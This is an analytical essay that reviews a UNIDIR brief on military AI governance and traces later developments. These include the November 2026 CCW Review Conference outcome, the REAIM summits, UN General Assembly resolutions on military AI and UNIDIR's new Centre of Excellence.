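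Such a document would fill a gap. Participants in the 2025 consultations said that large technology companies often have some process for privacy and responsible use, while specialized defence companies may not. They saw the lack of an authoritative framework for the private sector as a major problem, because without one each company makes its own judgements.

There does not appear to be a finished framework text for companies to follow. In February, UNIDIR (2026) announced that it had launched the framework, but it had launched only the project to develop it, and the same article sought collaborators for that work. The project's web page, last modified in August, still calls the framework "proposed" and describes its contents in the future tense. In late October, UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) still argued that states need one.

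The guidelines for states are further along. UNIDIR published them on 19 October 2026 to help governments write national strategies on AI in security and defence. They partly meet the brief's call for clear life cycle policies. Governments clearly have a use for them. At the 2025 consultations, participants referred to strategies from eight countries, including Kenya, India and Viet Nam, although some were general AI strategies that might also apply to the armed forces. Other states said they were writing a strategy or wanted to. The guidelines aren't binding, and a ministry would still need people and money to carry out its strategy.

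### Destabilization

Afina and Persi Paoli use "destabilization" for the ways AI could make the world less secure, inside and outside the military. These include proliferation, arms racing, disinformation, attacks on critical infrastructure and unintended social disruption. They admit that people disagree about the causes and about what "stability" means. Their first recommendation is a study of destabilization's drivers, methods and possible responses, which seems the right place to start because the area is so broad.

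Proliferation is hard to control partly because the same software can serve civilians and soldiers. Project Maven, an American military programme launched in 2017, reportedly began by adapting a commercial image-recognition algorithm readily available online. An export official would have had little reason to block that algorithm. Participants in the consultations feared that armed groups would use such software for cyberattacks, propaganda and combat.

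Arms races can result from choices that make sense individually. Forces jam drones by cutting the radio link to their operators. A drone that navigates from a stored map doesn't need the link, so better jamming gives the other side a reason to build more autonomous drones. Afina also reports fears that AI could speed up a conventional conflict between nuclear-armed states, especially in South Asia, and that the difficulty of verifying what a rival has built adds to the pressure.

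AI can help cyber attackers find a way into a network, and attackers can corrupt the data a military AI system depends on, perhaps before anyone switches it on. A false detection could pass into an intelligence assessment and spread through allied networks before anyone notices. Even if the system doesn't fail, an attack may succeed by making commanders doubt the system and hesitate.

Afina and Persi Paoli suggest that efforts to identify who is behind an attack could learn from watermarks, hidden marks that let software detect AI-generated images or audio. This looks like one of their weaker ideas, because a watermark can identify the tool that made a picture but not necessarily the person or government that used it, and a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no mark. Labelling only some content may even help the propagandist. Afina and Mannsperger cite research reported by Google in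 which roughly one in seven users took unlabelled content to be unmodified.

### Controlling transfers without closing off access

The brief's second recommendation on destabilization is to adopt safeguards against malicious actors obtaining AI, balanced against "equitable access". Afina and Persi Paoli think the demand for access is helping to drive open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. They want more attention paid to the security of open-source AI, but they don't say where the balance between safeguards and access should lie.

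The arguments for and against controls on open-source AI are both strong. A country that can't afford to develop its own models can use open-source AI to monitor wildfires, plan disaster relief or reduce its dependence on a foreign supplier, but an armed group can download the same model. Many of the countries that most want access are also those most worried about armed groups, so opinion on controls doesn't simply divide rich states from poor ones.

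Participants in the consultations suggested end-user agreements, digital traces showing where a system has gone, and licences based on risk. These could work for a product sold to a known customer, but would do little to control a model already on thousands of computers, because nobody can recall it. Governments could therefore achieve more by controlling what remains scarce, such as military training data, specialized sensors and the engineering that connects a model to a weapon. Developers would also need to consider the risks before releasing a model, since they cannot prevent copying afterwards.

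### Soft law, a treaty and the lessons of cyber norms

Afina and Persi Paoli also want norms for states, companies and other non-state actors, with clear responsibilities, rewards for good behaviour and direct consequences for bad behaviour. They leave open whether the norms should be a treaty or soft law, such as a code of conduct. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe the existing tools, which include the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions, export controls and voluntary norms. States can use several of these at once, and a voluntary code would not release them from their existing legal obligations.

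Cyberspace offers the closest precedent. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Russia, China and the United States agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour online. On 18 September 2026 UNIDIR published its study on applying such norms to military AI. The study looks for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building, and for areas where views converge.

Some of the 2015 norms would transfer to AI more easily than others. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public applies whatever tool the attacker uses, so extending it to AI should be simple. The norm on responsibly reporting software vulnerabilities would be valuable where many armies buy the same model, though an army that finds a flaw in an enemy's system has a strong incentive not to report it. The norm on trying to prevent the spread of malicious tools would face the same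 dual-use problem as any other control on AI.

The cyber record also shows how little a norm can achieve without consequences for breaking it. In December 2015, months after the expert group reached agreement, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. The norm did not prevent the attack, though it gave other governments a standard to cite.

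A treaty would create firmer obligations, but only for the states that joined, and secret software would be just as hard to check. Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to revise as the technology changes, but it lacks the "direct consequences" that Afina and Persi Paoli ask for. Procurement could create some of these consequences for companies, because a government can write a voluntary standard into a contract and refuse to pay a supplier that breaks it. Procurement would have much less effect on a powerful state that makes its own weapons.

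## How the brief relates to the CCW, REAIM and the UN General Assembly

Whether states want a treaty or a voluntary code, they need somewhere to agree on it. They discuss military AI in three main places, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the result as fragmented. The rules differ a good deal:

| | CCW talks | REAIM summits | UN General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons | All military AI | Any subject its members raise |
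| Who takes part | 128 parties decide; other states and groups can attend | Governments, companies, academics and civil society, but not Russia | All 193 UN members |
| How states decide | By consensus, so one party can block a decision | Each state chooses whether to endorse the final text | By majority vote |
| Legal effect | A new protocol would bind the states that joined it | None | Its resolutions on this subject are recommendations |

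The brief has no legal force in the CCW, REAIM or the UN General Assembly. Afina and Persi Paoli end by offering outside expertise to First Committee discussions and the REAIM summits, and they mention the CCW only as a source of lessons. Several later texts resemble the brief, but this is weak evidence of influence, because UNIDIR had been making similar points to governments for years.

### The CCW and the November 2026 Review Conference

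The CCW's expert group on LAWS dates from 2016. Afina and Persi Paoli draw two lessons from its work, one about disputes over definitions and the other about the unsettled phrase "meaningful human control". These lessons help explain why the brief proposes a lexicon of different usages and a study of the human element.

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would cover only part of the brief's subject, leaving out logistics software and most intelligence analysis. It might not cover a program that recommends targets either, if a person approves each attack.

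The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what should follow the group's work. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for machines that can kill without human control.

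Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was weakened. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that hardly anyone could explain, then dropped it in favour of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

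The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They did not commit themselves to making it binding.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of the drafting happened behind closed doors, so some details may reflect one side's view. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, confirmed the main point in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and the parties had settled on "elaborate". Thoni expects the talks to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The talks could therefore return to the ideas behind "prohibitions and restrictions", although the text no longer includes those words.

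Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. The critics seem right about the mandate, since any party can still stop the instrument from becoming binding, but states now have a deadline and a text to produce.

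Nothing suggests that the brief affected this outcome. Its proposed lexicon would not have helped, because the delegations all understood what "negotiate" meant. Løvold reports that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

### REAIM and the Seoul Blueprint

The brief is most closely linked to REAIM, because Afina and Persi Paoli wrote it partly to support the second summit. The Netherlands started the summits in 2023 to widen the debate beyond LAWS and to involve companies and researchers, and the brief shares both aims. More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's Call to Action.

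About 60 states endorsed the second REAIM summit's twenty-point *Blueprint for Action* (REAIM, 2024), which has some counterpart to each of the brief's six areas. These states want a common understanding of the technology, confidence-building measures, appropriate human involvement, further discussion of data governance and responsible use throughout the life cycle. They also recognize the risks of arms races and escalation.

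In the Blueprint, states stress human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject Afina and Persi Paoli do not mention. The states say nothing specific about retiring old systems, which is one of the brief's more original concerns. Like Afina and Persi Paoli, the states weigh controls on dangerous AI against equitable access, but they protect access only in "non-military domains". Afina and Persi Paoli set no such limit, so their approach would offer more to a poor country's army.

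The similarities probably have another source. The Blueprint does not refer to the brief or to RAISE, and Afina writes that South Korea used the Blueprint to "crystallize" the views states had shared in the 2024 regional consultations.

### What states said in 2024

States held those consultations between February and June 2024, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Only the Singapore meeting came before Bellagio, so the participants who chose the six areas could not have relied on the combined results. Afina (2024), in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, lists six points on which states broadly agreed and five on which they differed. These are the closest matches with the brief:

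| Area in the brief | Closest finding in the consultations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Agreement on capacity-building and on regional dialogue |
| Trust building | Agreement on complying with international law and on involving companies, researchers and civil society |
| Human element | Agreement that it is key to accountability |
| Data practices | No listed agreement; states thought data governance needed more study |
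| Life cycle management | No direct match |
| Destabilization | Widely shared worries about escalation, but disagreement over which risks come first |

States also agreed that AI offers opportunities, which get little space in the brief. The brief's three governance areas match the states' views fairly well, but its three technical areas do not, possibly because specialists notice technical problems before diplomats do. Even the matches are not independent support for the brief, because Afina co-wrote it and also wrote the report on the consultations at about the same time.

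Besides ranking risks differently, states differed in their local circumstances, legal traditions, resources and "desired endgame". Afina argues that most such differences do no harm if states coordinate and understand one another's reasons. This is plausible for local circumstances but much less so for the endgame, because a state that wants a treaty and a state that wants to prevent one may understand each other well and still disagree, as they did in Geneva in November 2026.

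### The clearest sign that someone used the brief

The round tables at the 2025 consultations covered knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building and the human element. Afina writes that the choice of topics built on the six areas RAISE had identified, and cites the brief for details.

This shows that the brief was taken up, though on a small scale. UNIDIR was partly following its own agenda, and the three topics were for outsiders' round tables, not for the sessions where states discussed their policies. Adding capacity-building also brought the knowledge area closer to what states had asked for in 2024. The round tables covered destabilization and procurement as well, but Afina does not trace those topics to the brief. Data practices and life cycle management had no sessions of their own.

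### A smaller result in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Ermert reported that only 35 states signed its recommendations, well below the number in Seoul. The United States and China did not sign. The drop matters because a voluntary text gets most of its force from the states that support it.

Kenya announced in June that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security notes that the United States has become less supportive of REAIM but does not reject it as firmly as it rejects a UN role in governing AI. The summits may therefore remain one of the few places where American officials discuss military AI with a large group of other governments.

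### The General Assembly takes up military AI

The General Assembly had not adopted a resolution on military AI as a whole when the brief appeared, so Afina and Persi Paoli could cite only the Secretary-General's *New Agenda for Peace*.

On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, numbered 79/239 and titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (UN General Assembly, 2024). In it, states affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) explains that they also asked the Secretary-General to gather views from states and others and write a report. This request gave companies, researchers and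 civil society groups a formal way to contribute, which the brief argues for. No source shows that the resolution's sponsors, South Korea and the Netherlands, took the idea from the brief.

UNIDIR submitted its views for the Secretary-General's report, which he published in June 2025. UNIDIR (2025) followed in July with a policy road map that, like the brief, covers uses of AI beyond weapons.

Opposition grew when the subject returned to the First Committee. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved two resolutions on military AI by large majorities on 6 November 2025, with Russia and the United States opposed. One dealt with military AI in general and the other with AI in the command of nuclear weapons. China supported the general resolution, which the full Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/58. This set up three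 days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to support the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Many participants worried that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves people less time to judge them. They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and voluntary pledges. They reached consensus on none of these but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

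Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a negotiating or discussion body that any UN member can join. Several said such a group should focus on specific subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, both of which also appear in the brief.

The three largest military powers took different positions. The United States stayed away, having argued that UN decisions on the future of AI violate national sovereignty. China attended and supported a new process. Russia opposed binding measures but said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members. Just Security calls this suggestion "mischievous", perhaps, because American objections had already kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026. The commission also works by consensus, so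 Russia could block any result it disliked.

The South Korean and Dutch resolution passed for a third straight year in autumn 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement lists "structured dialogue" as a keyword. If the resolution sets up such a dialogue, the sponsors may have chosen something looser than the working group many states wanted.

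The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by vote, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a level of support that would not be enough in the CCW if one party objected. But even a large General Assembly vote doesn't oblige the states that develop these weapons to change anything.

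### Are there too many processes?

UNIDIR has defended the summits and other efforts outside the UN. Its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* describes REAIM and the American political declaration as "incubators" for international policy. The history supports this view, since the Netherlands and South Korea built interest through REAIM before they brought the subject to the General Assembly, and they might have found fewer supporters without the summits.

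Having several processes also means that discussion can continue if one stalls. The United States has suspended its work on the political declaration, but the other discussions have continued. No single process suits all the major powers. REAIM excludes Russia, and the United States boycotted the UN exchanges. Russia and the United States both take part in the CCW, where either can veto the result.

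Running several processes in parallel also has considerable drawbacks. HCSS's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, a joint project with a Canadian research centre, describes the field as "already crowded". Diplomats also have to follow UN groups on cyber, outer space and biological weapons, and Just Security warns that states of all sizes struggle to take part properly. In the 2024 consultations, states asked for clearer mandates for each process. A year later, participants wanted REAIM to avoid duplicating UN work, and many states preferred the UN for talks between governments.

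Coordination was harder in 2026 because the First Committee met in October, before the CCW Review Conference had decided what would happen to the LAWS talks. States that wanted a new UN process had to either act without knowing that decision or lose several months waiting for it.

Just Security favours a working group as a central forum for military AI governance, and suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join. That looked like a reasonable concession in July, but it looks less so after the November conference, because the sponsors could gain two reluctant members and lose the ability to decide anything. A majority rule would at least let willing states produce guidance, though without the United States that guidance would leave out one of the main users of military AI.

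A clearer division of work among the three forums might help more than merging them. REAIM is well placed to involve companies and develop practical guidance, and every government can discuss military AI in the General Assembly. The CCW has the narrower job of writing rules for autonomous weapons, which it can do only if its parties agree.

### UNIDIR's own centre and forum

Afina and Persi Paoli call for an "independent, neutral and trusted platform" on which governments and people outside government can develop solutions together, and they have RAISE in mind for this. They also propose separate platforms on data and on destabilization.

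UNIDIR has since launched a more permanent body, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, on 17 June 2026. This was the last day of the Geneva exchanges, and UNIDIR held a two-day conference immediately afterwards. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The American contribution is surprising because the United States did not attend the exchanges that week. The US government may find a research centre easier to accept than a process in which other governments could vote on rules.

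On 20 October Geiss announced that the centre would launch a forum two days later for people "from every relevant sector and all over the world". The report describes it as the first international forum for the key players, although RAISE and REAIM came earlier. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do but gave more detail about two related projects, the voluntary framework for industry and an initiative on armed groups that misuse AI. The latter addresses one of the brief's concerns about destabilization.

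The centre and forum come close to the platform the brief asks for, and UNIDIR seems to be carrying out its own plan. But UNIDIR now has RAISE, a conference series, a centre and a forum covering much of the same ground, and a foreign ministry with one official for all disarmament matters cannot attend everything. Governments have asked for clear mandates elsewhere, and it would help if UNIDIR explained how its own initiatives differ.
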